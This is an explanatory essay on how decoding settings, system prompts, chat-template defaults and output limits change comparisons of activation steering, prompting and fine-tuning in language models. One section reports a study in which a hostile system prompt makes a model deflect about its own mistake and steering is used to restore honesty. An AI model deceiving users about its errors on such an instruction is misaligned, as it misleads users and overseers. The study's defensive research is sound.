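In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) tested steering under both greedy decoding and sampling. To make the model reason step by step, they add steering vectors to its cache once, after it has read the question. The cache stores what the model has computed about earlier tokens for use in writing later ones. They used greedy decoding for their main results. Because steering shifts the logits, they also sampled with five seeds to see whether the effect would hold when tokens were drawn at random.

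They compared steered and unsteered versions of six models on four question-answering benchmarks. Steering was ahead in 20 of the 24 comparisons under greedy decoding, but only in 14 under sampling. Its average gain fell from about 1.3 points to 0.65. In six cases, steering helped under greedy decoding and hurt under sampling:

| Model and benchmark | Change, greedy | Change, sampling |
|---|---|---|
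| Llama 3.2 1B, CommonsenseQA | +1.64 | −0.67 |
| Qwen2 0.5B, ARC-Challenge | +0.85 | −2.09 |
| Qwen2 0.5B, GSM8K | +0.60 | −0.46 |
| Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | +0.53 | −0.38 |
| SmolLM2 360M, GSM8K | +0.46 | −0.21 |
| Phi-4-mini, CommonsenseQA | +0.22 | −0.70 |

Most of these changes are too small to mean much individually, but all six reversals go in the same direction, which is more informative. Belitsky and colleagues chose the steering strengths with a small search for each model and benchmark. If they ran that search under greedy decoding, some loss under sampling would follow from the argument about strength and temperature.

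They describe steering under sampling as better than or on par with the baseline. This overstates the results in a few cases, such as Qwen2 on CommonsenseQA, where steering scored 3.3 points below the baseline.

Under greedy decoding, they also tested prompting by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. Steering beat this prompt in only 13 of the 24 comparisons. They didn't test the prompt under sampling, where steering lost half of its average gain. Prompting might have beaten steering there, but it might also have done worse than under greedy decoding.

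### What greedy decoding buys and what it hides

Chang and Yasin (2025) used greedy decoding in all their experiments for *Fusion Steering*. Their method steers Gemma-2 2B towards correct answers to factual questions, using activations recorded while the model reads the right answer and an explanation. They wanted one reproducible output for each question and method, so that any difference would come from the steering rather than random sampling. Stable scores also made it easier to tune the steering strength separately for each question. They accepted less diverse output and left a test with sampling to future work.

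These are good reasons, especially for the tuning, where a choice between two strengths based on a single sampled answer may come down to luck. But greedy decoding is less repeatable than Chang and Yasin suggest when they write that it ensures "complete determinism". Small rounding differences, which depend on the hardware and on how the software batches requests, can change which of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities is chosen. *SyntaxBench* (2026), a benchmark of character-level tasks, therefore promises the same outputs only for a given version of the software, and plans to record the graphics card and software version for every run.

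In the coding experiments, greedy decoding hardly made the scores more repeatable. The share of tasks solved had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.8 points across greedy runs, no smaller than under sampling. Two greedy runs of DeepSWE typically first differed at token 56, compared with token 5 at temperature 1. In one case, two greedy runs of Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens, then phrased the next step differently and searched different places, and only one solved the task. Chang and Yasin's outputs are probably much more repeatable, because short answers to factual questions leave less room for small differences to grow.

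Greedy decoding also hides how varied a model's answers are. If a steered model has a 55% chance of starting an answer with a refusal, greedy decoding makes it refuse every time. A prompted model with a 95% chance looks exactly the same. Sampling can reveal this difference. On r2e-gym, DeepSWE solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt at temperature 1, but it would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% all five times. (How many samples a comparison needs is a matter for its design.)

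Chang and Yasin tested Fusion Steering on 260 questions that the unsteered model had answered incorrectly under greedy decoding. Under the same strict grading, the unsteered model got 0% right and the best steering method got 13.1%. But the 0% follows from how they selected the questions, because greedy decoding repeats the same wrong answers. Under sampling, the unsteered model would probably have got some of them right, because sampling can pick tokens other than the most probable one. The 13.1-point gain therefore probably overstates the benefit of steering, even before we consider that the steering vectors came from the correct answers.

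Loops are another problem, particularly for steered text. Suppose a model is repeating a five-token phrase, and at each step the phrase's next token has a probability of 0.95 and a single alternative has 0.05. At temperature 1, the model has a 23% chance of leaving the loop during each repetition. The chance falls to 1.4% at temperature 0.5 and to zero under greedy decoding. If steering produces more such loops than prompting does, greedy decoding will make steering look worse. Chang and Yasin saw the syntax of some steered answers break down, which they describe as a trade-off of steering at low temperatures.

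A temperature of 1 doesn't guarantee that the model will leave its loop, because top-p can remove the alternative before sampling. *Steering by Influence* (2026) generates its steered text at temperature 1, which on its own would suggest ordinary sampling, but its top-p of 0.3 makes decoding nearly greedy. Turner and colleagues used the same temperature and top-p for ActAdd. Under these settings, the model in this example would stay in its loop unless the repetition penalty of 1.2 in *Steering by Influence* broke it.

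## System prompts: part of the background for one method, the whole treatment for another

An experimenter can give every intervention method the same temperature, even if it doesn't affect them all equally. The system prompt is harder to hold constant. It is part of the background for steering and fine-tuning, but for prompting it is often the intervention itself, because the instruction to mention lighthouses usually goes there.

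The rule "use the same system prompt for every method" therefore fails if taken literally. If every model gets "You are a helpful assistant", the prompted model has no order to follow. If every model gets the lighthouse order, the experiment measures what steering adds to prompting, which is a reasonable but different question. An experimenter can instead give every model the same base text and add the order only for the prompted model.

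### Where the order goes

Louapre's Eiffel Tower study follows this design, with the order to mention the tower added to a plain system prompt.

In AxBench, the order comes directly before the user's instruction instead. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for a prompt that brings in the concept "even if it doesn't directly answer the question", and allowed it to include examples. This encourages answers that include the concept at the expense of relevance, but it doesn't seem to have done much harm, since the prompted answers in Heyman and Vandeputte's run on the larger model still scored high for relevance.

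Both studies used one wording per concept, but a lucky or unlucky wording affects Louapre's result more. AxBench has 500 concepts per task, so good and bad wordings largely average out, and the score reflects how well a typical prompt written by GPT-4o-mini works. Louapre's result depends on one sentence about one landmark. His gap between prompting and steering is probably too wide for the wording to explain, but wording could explain a narrow gap measured this way.

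### Text that the chat template adds

A model can receive a system prompt that the experimenter never wrote. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 has a default system prompt but Qwen3 doesn't, according to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us*. Qwen's *Key Concepts* confirms that there is no default from Qwen3 on.

Qwen3.8, from 2026, adds a different kind of text. Its template has a setting for how hard the model should reason, which seems to work by inserting a sentence into the system prompt, as edwardyoon79 points out in *Update chat_template.jinja*. In *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates*, scchow quotes the sentence and says the official default is the highest level, "xhigh".

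The table shows the system text that reaches each model, using the example system prompt from Qwen's documentation.

| Model | Experimenter gives no system prompt | Experimenter gives "You are a cat." |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant. | You are a cat. |
| Qwen3 | nothing | You are a cat. |
| Qwen3.8, default effort | Reasoning effort is set to xhigh. Please think carefully through the task … | presumably the same sentence together with "You are a cat." |

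The rest of the Qwen3.8 sentence is an instruction to check assumptions, consider alternatives and put correctness first. In scchow's modified template, the default level is "medium", which adds no text. Two laboratories could therefore both report running Qwen3.8 without a system prompt, even though one laboratory's template had added an instruction to think carefully.

Qwen2.5's default system prompt can confound a comparison. If an experimenter writes a system prompt only for the prompted model, the steered model keeps the default, which identifies it as Qwen and a helpful assistant, while the prompted model gets only the lighthouse instruction. Prompting then both adds the instruction and removes the default. If the instruction goes before the user's question instead, as in AxBench, both models keep the default.

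The effect of those twelve words may be small, but writing out the same base system prompt for every method easily avoids it. Leaving the system prompt empty also differs from omitting it. In Hugging Face's *chat template.jinja*, a Qwen2.5-type template, the default appears only if the conversation doesn't start with a system message, so an empty message suppresses it.

### System prompts and steering over ten turns

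A system prompt appears once, at the start of a conversation, whereas steering usually acts on every token the model writes. This difference hardly matters for a single answer but could matter in a long conversation. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods over ten turns.

They studied which values an assistant expresses when a user pushes it towards the same value or the opposite one. In one scenario, a user asks whether to leave a stable job for more independent but less predictable work, and the assistant can lean towards self-direction or security. Other scenarios set universalism, a concern for everyone's welfare, against power. Each pair of values had five scenarios, and another model, Gemma 4 31B, played the user.

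The experimenters tested Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B as assistants under seven conditions. One had no push, two had a push only from the user, and in the other four the experimenters also pushed the assistant, either with or against the user. In those four, they used a system prompt, steering with a difference of averages, or an adaptive version of one of these. Adaptive steering weakens the push when the activations already point in the right direction. Adaptive prompting inserts a reminder when a judge model detects that the assistant is drifting. The experimenters ran every combination with five random seeds.

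GPT-OSS-120B scored the coherence of each answer from 0 to 100. Repetition was the share of an answer's sentences that closely resembled a sentence from an earlier turn. The table gives coherence, with repetition in brackets, for conversations in which both the intervention and the user pushed towards security.

| Model | No push | System prompt | Steering | Adaptive steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
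| Qwen3-14B | 83.5 (0.09) | 78.5 (0.10) | 25.0 (0.74) | 46.3 (0.45) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.9 (0.03) | 92.8 (0.11) | 28.5 (0.27) | 74.1 (0.09) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.1 (0.02) | 92.9 (0.07) | 79.3 (0.06) | 84.2 (0.06) |

On Qwen, steering towards security raised repetition from 0.09 to 0.74, while the system prompt barely changed it. But when steering and the user both pushed towards self-direction, with the same steering strength, repetition stayed at 0.09 and coherence was 87.7, higher than with no push. A study that tested only this direction would have found no damage. The harmful direction also depends on the model. Steering towards power rather than universalism damaged Qwen's text, but for both Llama models the damage came from steering towards universalism.

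Llama-3.1-8B became almost as incoherent as Qwen, but its measured repetition was much lower. The measure compares sentences only with earlier turns, so it can miss a loop inside one answer. In one printed conversation, the 70B model's fifth answer becomes "lack of lack of lack of", which may count as a single long sentence.

The choice of steering strength also affected these results. Liscio and colleagues tried three strengths per model and used the smallest that clearly changed the expressed values, with the same strength for both directions. For Llama-3.1-8B steered towards security, coherence was 90.3 at strength 3, 28.5 at strength 4, which they used, and 11.6 at strength 5. At strength 3, steering would have looked nearly as coherent as prompting, though it might have had little effect on the values. None of the strengths tested on Qwen kept coherence that high, since it was already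 down to 45.7 at strength 2.

### Prompts that fade

The system prompts kept the text fluent, but their effect often faded. Liscio and colleagues tracked the expressed values with a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations. When both the system prompt and the user pushed Llama-3.1-8B towards power, the assistant moved that way for three or four turns, then drifted back, reaching the universalism side by turn 7. The values drifted less under steering, and the text in this condition was still fairly coherent, scoring 84.8 against 92.7 for prompting. Prompting could therefore look better than steering after three turns but worse after ten.

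Some of the fading is unrelated to the prompt. Qwen's score on the probe fell by 1.96 between the first and last turns with a system prompt for self-direction and a user pushing towards security, and by 1.18 with the same user but no system prompt.

Steering's apparent stability also calls for caution. Liscio and colleagues note that looping text produces nearly constant probe scores, so a lack of drift in a collapsed conversation isn't a success. They also derived the steering vectors from the same texts they used to train the probe. They ran the probe in a separate pass without steering, which keeps the vector from raising the score directly, but the probe may still give higher scores to the kind of text that the vector produces.

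A single system prompt may also be a weak form of prompting for long conversations. With reminders, Llama-3.1-8B stayed on the power side for all ten turns and was as coherent as before. Reminders didn't help in general, and for self-direction and security they did no better than the plain system prompt. But they barely reduced fluency, so a comparison over many turns should include them.

Liscio and colleagues don't report the temperature or the output limit. This makes the repetition figures hard to interpret, because a higher temperature or a repetition penalty might have broken some of the loops. They ran the assistants with Hugging Face's library, where the default temperature depends on the model, so Qwen and Llama may have run at different temperatures.

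### Steering against a hostile system prompt

In *Model vs. User*, the system prompt is an alternative to steering. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) instead used steering to counteract the system prompt. They used the prompt to instruct a model to be dishonest or dismissive, then tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering.

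In the honesty test, the system prompt describes a mistake that the model has made, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and a user asks about it. The honest and dishonest versions of the prompt differ only in a closing instruction, either to report truthfully or to deflect. Herbster and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9 with a limit of 1,024 tokens. A judge model scored honesty and coherence from 0 to 100. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B on 112 scenarios:

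| System prompt | Steering | Honesty | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| honest | none | 93 | 95 |
| dishonest | none | 24 | 94 |
| dishonest | fixed vector, all tokens | 75 | 89 |
| dishonest | fixed vector, answer only | 38 | 91 |
| dishonest | selective, all tokens | 77 | 87 |
| dishonest | selective, answer only | 42 | 89 |

Selective steering changes a token's activation only if it falls on the dishonest side of a boundary, and moves it to a set value on the honest side.

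The closing instruction alone changes honesty by 69 points, more than any steering method does. The measured benefit of steering also depends on the system prompt. Steering gains up to 53 points under the dishonest prompt but could gain at most 7 under the honest one. Two papers could test the same vector at the same strength and report very different effects because their system prompts left different amounts of room for improvement.

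Much of the recovery comes from steering the prompt itself. When Herbster and colleagues steered all tokens, which also changed the model's activations on the dishonest instruction, the gain was about 50 points. It fell to between 14 and 18 points when they steered only the answer. "Steering with the same system prompt" can therefore describe two quite different experiments, depending on whether researchers also apply the vector to the system prompt's tokens.

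In the table, the honest system prompt scores 93 and the best steering method 77, while on compassion the gap is only 81 to 78. But Herbster and colleagues want a defence for when an attacker controls the system prompt and the defender can't simply replace it. A fair comparison with prompting would put an honest instruction somewhere the defender does control, such as after the user's question. Neither of their unsteered baselines shows how well that would work.

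They also searched widely for steering settings. For the fixed vector they tried five strengths at each of 80 layers and seem to have picked the best combination on the test prompts, so its score is probably somewhat too high. They required at least 90% of the honest baseline's coherence. Liscio and colleagues didn't use this safeguard, which may be one reason their steered text held up worse. Over several turns the fixed vector still caused the most repetition, while the most cautious selective method stayed close to the unsteered honest model. The jump to 0.74 on Qwen is therefore not typical of all steering.

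### A strength setting for prompts

An experimenter can turn a steering vector up or down, but a system prompt seems to be either there or not. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, gave prompting a comparable dial. At every step they run the model twice, once with the target system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant", and combine the logits:

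z = z_target + α(z_target − z_default)

With α = 0 this is ordinary prompting. Larger values exaggerate whatever the target prompt changes. Suppose "bag" has a logit of 2 under both prompts, and the lighthouse order raises the logit of "lighthouse" from 0 to 1.5. If these are the only candidates and the temperature is 1, "lighthouse" has a probability of 38% at α = 0, 73% at α = 1 and 92% at α = 2.

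Dong and colleagues tested five models at temperature 0. On IFEval, the test of formatting instructions, α = 1 raised every model's score by 1.1 to 8.5 points. The average gain in their results table is 3.1 points, although they give it as 5.2 in the text. At α = 2, four of the five models did worse than with ordinary prompting, so a prompt, like a steering vector, can be too strong.

Raising α made more difference when the prompt went against the model's training. With ordinary prompting, Qwen2.5 14B still solved 91% of school mathematics problems when its system prompt told it to play a weak student. It solved 31.5% at α = 1 and 11% at α = 2. Researchers who tested only ordinary prompting might have concluded that prompts can't produce this behaviour. However, when the same model was told to play a strong student, its score also fell, from 92.5% to 75.5% at α = 2.

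They also wrote the IFEval system prompts in five ways with the same meaning. The scores match those of Qwen2.5 7B:

| Wording | Ordinary prompting | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| list | 63.8 | 65.0 |
| sentences | 56.8 | 68.6 |
| concise | 57.6 | 65.7 |
| structured | 62.5 | 66.9 |
| emphatic | 62.6 | 67.0 |

Under ordinary prompting, the wording alone makes a difference of 7 points. At α = 1, the best wording (the list) and the worst swap places. Dong and colleagues advise writing a good prompt first and then setting α, but here that would have given 65.0 instead of 68.6. Part of the 3.6-point difference may be chance, but it is still a reason to search over wording and strength together.

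In their test, moving the formatting instructions from the user's message, where the original IFEval puts them, to the system prompt changed strict accuracy by at most 0.3 points on any model. That is a surprisingly small change given how much rewording affected the scores, so the test would be worth repeating. It also covered only single answers to requests for a certain format, so it provides little evidence about whether a model keeps following a system prompt for ten turns.

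Dong and colleagues didn't compare their method with activation steering. The method takes about twice the computation of ordinary prompting and requires access to the logits, which not everyone who can write a prompt has. But anyone who can steer a model's activations can also read its logits, so the need for logits is no reason to leave the method out of a laboratory comparison.

### What a prompting baseline needs

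A fair prompting baseline needs several wordings, and an experimenter should choose among them the same way they choose among steering strengths. AxBench could do this without changing its design. GPT-4o-mini would write 14 prompts per concept, and the five instructions now used to choose the steering strength would be used to choose the prompt, with the other five used to score it. Prompting would then require as many judged answers as each steering method does now.

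Giving each method the same number of tries doesn't guarantee an equally broad search, though. Fourteen paraphrases of one sentence may all behave alike, while 14 steering strengths can range from no effect to gibberish. It would be better to use some of the tuning budget on options that differ more, such as a prompt with examples, a reminder in later turns, or different values of the strength α. Five wordings at three strengths make 15 configurations, about as many as steering gets in AxBench.

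A company that deploys a model can test many prompts, so the best one, scored on questions not used to choose it, is the relevant comparison for a tuned steering vector. Someone who writes a single prompt will get a score closer to the median. Reporting both the best and median scores would show whether steering beats good prompting or only careless prompting.

Finally, a paper has to state where the prompt appeared (in the system prompt, before the user's question, or repeated during the conversation) and whether it replaced a default prompt or was added to one. The simplest way to do this is to print the complete text the model received under each method, including what the chat template added.

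## Output limits: where a steered text breaks down

The output limit caps how many tokens the model may write without affecting which ones it picks, but it can still change a comparison. A low limit can cut an answer off before the model reaches a conclusion. A higher limit gives the text produced under each intervention method more room to go wrong, for instance by falling into a loop. The limit also determines how much text the judge reads, which matters because LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers.

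### A constant risk at every token

Suppose a text has a probability h of starting to loop at each token, and never recovers once it has started. The share of texts that are still sound after L tokens is then

(1 − h)^L

In this invented example, h = 0.002 might describe strong steering and h = 0.0001 prompting.

| Tokens written | Sound texts, h = 0.002 | Sound texts, h = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 77% | 99% |
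| 256 | 60% | 97% |
| 512 | 36% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 13% | 90% |
| 4,096 | 0% | 66% |

The gap between the two methods grows from about 20 points at 128 tokens to almost 60 at 512, although neither method has changed. It peaks at around 1,600 tokens and then shrinks, because by then almost all the steered texts have failed.

A higher output limit can also reverse the ranking of steering and prompting. Suppose a sound steered answer scores 1.8 out of 2, a sound prompted answer scores 1.3 because it expresses the concept less clearly, and a looping answer scores 0. With a limit of 128 tokens, steering averages 1.39 and prompting 1.28, but at 512 tokens steering falls to 0.65 and prompting only to 1.24.

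An answer can't start looping once it has finished. If a sound answer takes 300 tokens, 55% of the steered answers reach that length without looping. Raising the limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens only makes the loops in the rest longer.

Once a model starts repeating itself, it rarely stops before the output limit. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026), sixteen unsteered models continued openings such as "Actually," for up to 4,096 tokens without a chat template. Between 1.9% and 10.3% of the texts became repetitive, depending on the model family, and more than 96% of those kept repeating until the limit.

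Assuming a constant risk is less realistic. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, trained simple classifiers to predict loops from the activations of three unsteered models. On two of them, the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop began, so some texts are at higher risk well before a reader would notice anything. Only a few percent of answers looped. If we assume 3% and an average length of 500 tokens, h is about 0.00006, so the 0.0001 in the table is a plausible order of magnitude for unsteered text.

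The formula also leaves out the probability of staying in a loop, which *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), a paper on repetition in pruned models, separates from the risk of entering one. Small changes in this probability have large effects because they compound with each token. If the probability is 0.99 per token, 37% of loops last another 100 tokens, compared with only 0.6% if it is 0.95. A repetition penalty that lowers this probability therefore also reduces the damage that a higher output limit can do.

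Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, can replace the constant h with a risk that varies along the text. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, apply it to answers to mathematics problems, measuring time in tokens. An answer can end correctly or incorrectly. They treat an answer that reaches the limit as censored rather than wrong, meaning that its eventual length and correctness are unknown. A comparison of steering and prompting could use "started looping" and "ended normally" as the two outcomes. One run at a high limit would then show how each method performs at every lower limit.

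### Steered text at different lengths

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compares prompting, fine-tuning and steering on texts of at most 100 tokens. When steering succeeded in introducing the concept, the text became less fluent, partly through repetition. Macocco and colleagues report in a footnote that the relative changes in their measures were negligible at 300 tokens. With h = 0.002, however, the share of sound texts would fall from 82% at 100 tokens to 55% at 300, so steering should have looked clearly worse at the higher limit.

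They give no figures for this check, so it could hide a moderate change in one method. If the result holds, some steered texts may be more likely to break down than others. Suppose steering sends 30% of texts into a loop almost immediately and leaves the others at h = 0.0001. Then 69% of texts are sound at 100 tokens and 68% at 300, so raising the limit reveals little more of the damage. Early loops are plausible here because the experiment used no repetition penalty and a top-p of 0.6, which removes many of the alternatives that could break a loop.

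Louapre's results suggest the opposite, since his steered text became less fluent when he doubled the limit, though he also changed the set of prompts. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, can't settle the question because they changed the limit with the kind of text. They allowed 50 tokens for summaries of chats, 150 for news articles and 300 for scientific papers. At high steering strengths, the models first invented facts that fitted the steering and then repeated words associated with it.

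The longest steered texts come from an art installation based on Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon*. Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, had Llama-3.2 3B continue its own output in passages of 150 tokens, at temperature 0.8 with a repetition penalty of 1.2. The story was supposed to become calmer or stormier along a planned course. An LLM judge labelled each passage clean or degenerate, with the degenerate ones including incoherent text, refusals, and stories that had shifted to other characters.

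In runs of 529 passages, the judge rated 44% degenerate with prompting, 50% with no intervention and 65% with ordinary steering. But steering followed the planned course much better, with a correlation of 0.80 compared with 0.36 for prompting. Which method did better depends on how much avoiding degenerate text matters compared with following the planned course.

Wei and colleagues chose their steering settings by generating single continuations and discarding settings whose output a judge rated too incoherent. The settings that passed this test still produced mostly degenerate text in the long runs. A steering strength that keeps a single continuation coherent may therefore be too high for a long text.

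Whether a passage was clean also depended on the text before it. After ten clean passages, 82% of the next passages were clean, but after ten degenerate ones only 28% were. Both the higher risk after bad text and the possibility of recovery contradict the simple formula. If 18% of the clean texts failed at each passage and never recovered, 14% would be clean after ten passages. If 28% of the failed texts also recovered at each passage, the clean share would instead level off at about 61%. This calculation is rough because real contexts mix clean and degenerate passages, but it shows that a gap between methods can stop growing.

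Recovery was probably easier here than in Kwon and Zou's experiment, because the repetition penalty helps the model leave a loop but doesn't help it correct a story about the wrong characters.

The number of turns in a conversation has a similar effect to the output limit. When Herbster and colleagues steered a model towards compassion with a fixed vector, its coherence declined over ten turns, while their two selective methods kept it stable. In their five-turn honesty test, all three methods stayed coherent. The shorter test might have missed a later decline, although the two tests also differed in behaviour and scenarios.

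A method's control can also weaken in longer texts without the text becoming less fluent. *LaPA²* (2025) studies methods that guide a model with a prefix, which are closer to prompting than to steering. With one of these methods, the second half of the text had the requested sentiment in 92% of 256-token texts but only 75% of 512-token texts. The first halves stayed above 92%. A higher token limit could therefore reduce both the fluency of steered texts and the concept scores of prompted texts.

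*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) proposes steering strongly at first and then gradually reducing the strength, because constant steering can cause repetition. This should make loops late in the text less likely, but the target behaviour might fade as the steering weakens.

### Answers that never reach their conclusion

If a mathematics answer gives its result in the last line, a low token limit can cut off a correct solution before the result, so that it is marked wrong. Some models write much more than others before they answer, so the limit can also change how the models rank. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, ran four models with greedy decoding at seven limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens. They used GSM8K, competition problems (MATH-500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The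 figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Limit | Best model | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | Llama-3.3 70B, 62.4 | GPT-OSS 20B, 48.6 |
| GSM8K | 1,024 | GPT-OSS 20B, 92.3 | Qwen-3 32B, 80.2 |
| MATH-500 | 1,024 | Llama-3.3 70B, 63.3 | GPT-OSS 20B, 48.2 |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 70.8 | Llama-3.3 70B, 67.1 |
| GPQA | 512 | Llama-3 8B, 21.2 | Llama-3.3 70B, 13.6 |
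| GPQA | 1,024 | Llama-3.3 70B, 40.9 | GPT-OSS 20B, 27.8 |
| GPQA | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0 | Llama-3.3 70B, 50.0 |

The best model changes with the token limit on all three benchmarks, though GPT-OSS's leads at 4,096 tokens on MATH-500 and GPQA aren't statistically significant. Much of the change comes from unfinished answers, which count as wrong. On GPQA, Qwen-3 32B left 59.7% of its answers unfinished at 4,096 tokens, compared with 0.5% for Llama-3.3 70B. On the MATH-500 problems that all four models finished at that limit, Qwen-3 did best. These problems are probably easier than average, so this isn't the ranking we would get with no limit.

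Guedes de Souza and Panisson also found that 3% to 19% of questions went from right to wrong at a higher limit, even when the model finished its answer under both limits. They attribute this to overthinking. But the limit doesn't affect which tokens the model picks, so with perfectly repeatable greedy decoding, an answer that ends within 512 tokens would be identical at a limit of 1,024. Small numerical differences between runs are a more likely cause.

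These are four different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate an intervention. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, come closer by running the same Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode on and off. With thinking on, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and both count towards the limit. On GSM8K with greedy decoding, the results were:

| Limit | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Unfinished, thinking on |
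|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 87.5% | 18.0% | 98.6% |
| 512 | 93.1% | 56.9% | 62.6% |

Thinking caught up only at 2,048 tokens. On a set of other reasoning tasks, it overtook the direct answers somewhere between 1,024 and 2,048.

Nie and colleagues split the accuracy into two parts:

accuracy = F·a + (1 − F)·b

Overall accuracy is Fa + (1 − F)b, where F is the share of answers that finish within the limit, a is the accuracy of finished answers, and b is the accuracy of unfinished ones. At 512 tokens this gives 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%. Unfinished answers can still be right because the scoring program takes a number from the incomplete text. The model rarely made mistakes when it finished, so its low overall score is weak evidence about its reasoning.

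Giving the reasoning and the answer separate limits can recover part of the lost accuracy. On MATH-500, Nie and colleagues passed unfinished reasoning to a second run that only had to answer, which raised accuracy from 71.0% to 74.0%. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) limits only the thinking and reports almost the same accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 with 256 tokens of thinking as with no limit. A 256-token limit can therefore have little effect or severely reduce accuracy, depending on whether the model can still answer after reaching it.

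### Fine-tuning that changes the length of answers

Fine-tuning for reasoning can lengthen answers so much that a low output limit makes the training look worse. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), Phi-4 scored 78.9% with about 380 tokens per answer, while its fine-tuned version, Phi-4-reasoning, scored 72.2% with about 6,070. A limit of 1,024 tokens reduced Phi-4-reasoning's score to 53.5%. Scores for models that don't reason at length stayed fairly stable, so the limit probably widened Phi-4's lead from about 7 points to about 25.

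Training can also lengthen answers unintentionally. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), fine-tuning the reasoning model Olmo-3-7B on examples without reasoning left 41.8% of its chemistry answers unfinished. Almost all of these had reached the 32,768-token limit.

Some training makes answers shorter. In *Autodata* (2026), the share of unfinished answers from Qwen3.5-4B fell from 23.75% to 4.09% after training on synthetic problems, at a limit of 65,536 tokens. Such a model can gain accuracy just by finishing more often. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes a 14B model that reached its limit of 40,960 tokens on 60% of a set of coding problems, so its developers fine-tuned it to stop reasoning at 30,000 tokens and answer.

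Steering can shorten answers too. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, steered Qwen3-1.7B away from rechecking its work by adding a vector at paragraph breaks. The steered model produced 45.8% fewer tokens on GSM8K and lost only 0.8 points of accuracy. Under a tight token limit, it might score higher than the original model because it would finish more of its answers.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend an output limit high enough to avoid cutting answers off. Their common protocol allowed 32,768 tokens for most models but 4,096 for those built on Qwen2.5-Math. This difference doesn't affect comparisons among the Qwen2.5-Math models, but it could affect comparisons between them and the others.

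### When a higher limit stops helping

An output limit is high enough once raising it no longer changes the scores. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens corrected 197 of 512 answers and made none wrong. In a separate test, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens corrected none of 1,319 answers and made one wrong.

Some models need much higher output limits. In *GVS5H* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B reached a limit of 128,000 tokens in 150 of 500 coding runs, and raising the limit to 250,000 increased its score from 66.8 to 70.0. Two GPT-5.6 models never reached the 128,000-token limit.

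Most answers that reach a very high token limit may be stuck in loops, which raising the limit won't fix. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), only 31 of 45,000 answers reached 65,536 tokens, and 25 of those ended in exact repetition.

A token limit can cut off many answers without reducing the number that are correct. In one test in *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026), 248 of 348 outputs from a Gemma model reached a limit of 40 tokens and 60 reached a limit of 256, but the number of correct outputs was 84 at both limits. The outputs that finished only under the higher limit still had the wrong content or format.

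### Judges that prefer longer answers

When an LLM judge compares two open-ended answers, it tends to pick the longer one. An intervention method that makes the model write more can therefore win without making the answers better. In 2024 Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues published a length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. This version fits a statistical model to the judge's choices, with a term for the difference in length, and estimates the win rate for answers of equal length. Suppose two methods are equally good, but one produces longer answers, which adds 0.85 to its log-odds of winning. That method would win 70% of the comparisons before the correction and 50% after it.

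Researchers still use this correction. Herbster and colleagues, for instance, report length-controlled win rates to check whether steering has made a model less capable.

A tight output limit also reduces differences in length, but the judge then compares fragments, as in AxBench, which has a 128-token limit. With a high limit, loops can interfere with the length correction. A looping answer usually runs to the limit, so the longest steered answers may also be the worst. In De Negri and colleagues' data, checking only whether an answer had reached the limit identified loops almost perfectly. If the judge rejects these long answers because they are broken, the correction could wrongly attribute the rejections to length and restore some of the wins that steering lost through looping.

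## Comparisons with decoding held fixed, and what still changes the ranking

When the decoding settings stay the same, the ranking of steering, prompting and fine-tuning can still change with the task, the kind of model or the steering strength. For SAEs, it can also change with the choice of feature, although one study that found large gains from better features also sampled at a lower temperature than AxBench.

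### All three methods under one configuration

Macocco and colleagues used the same decoding settings for every method: temperature 1, top-p 0.6 and no repetition penalty. The models were Qwen3 with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters and SmolLM3 3B. They tested both a base version of each, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests.

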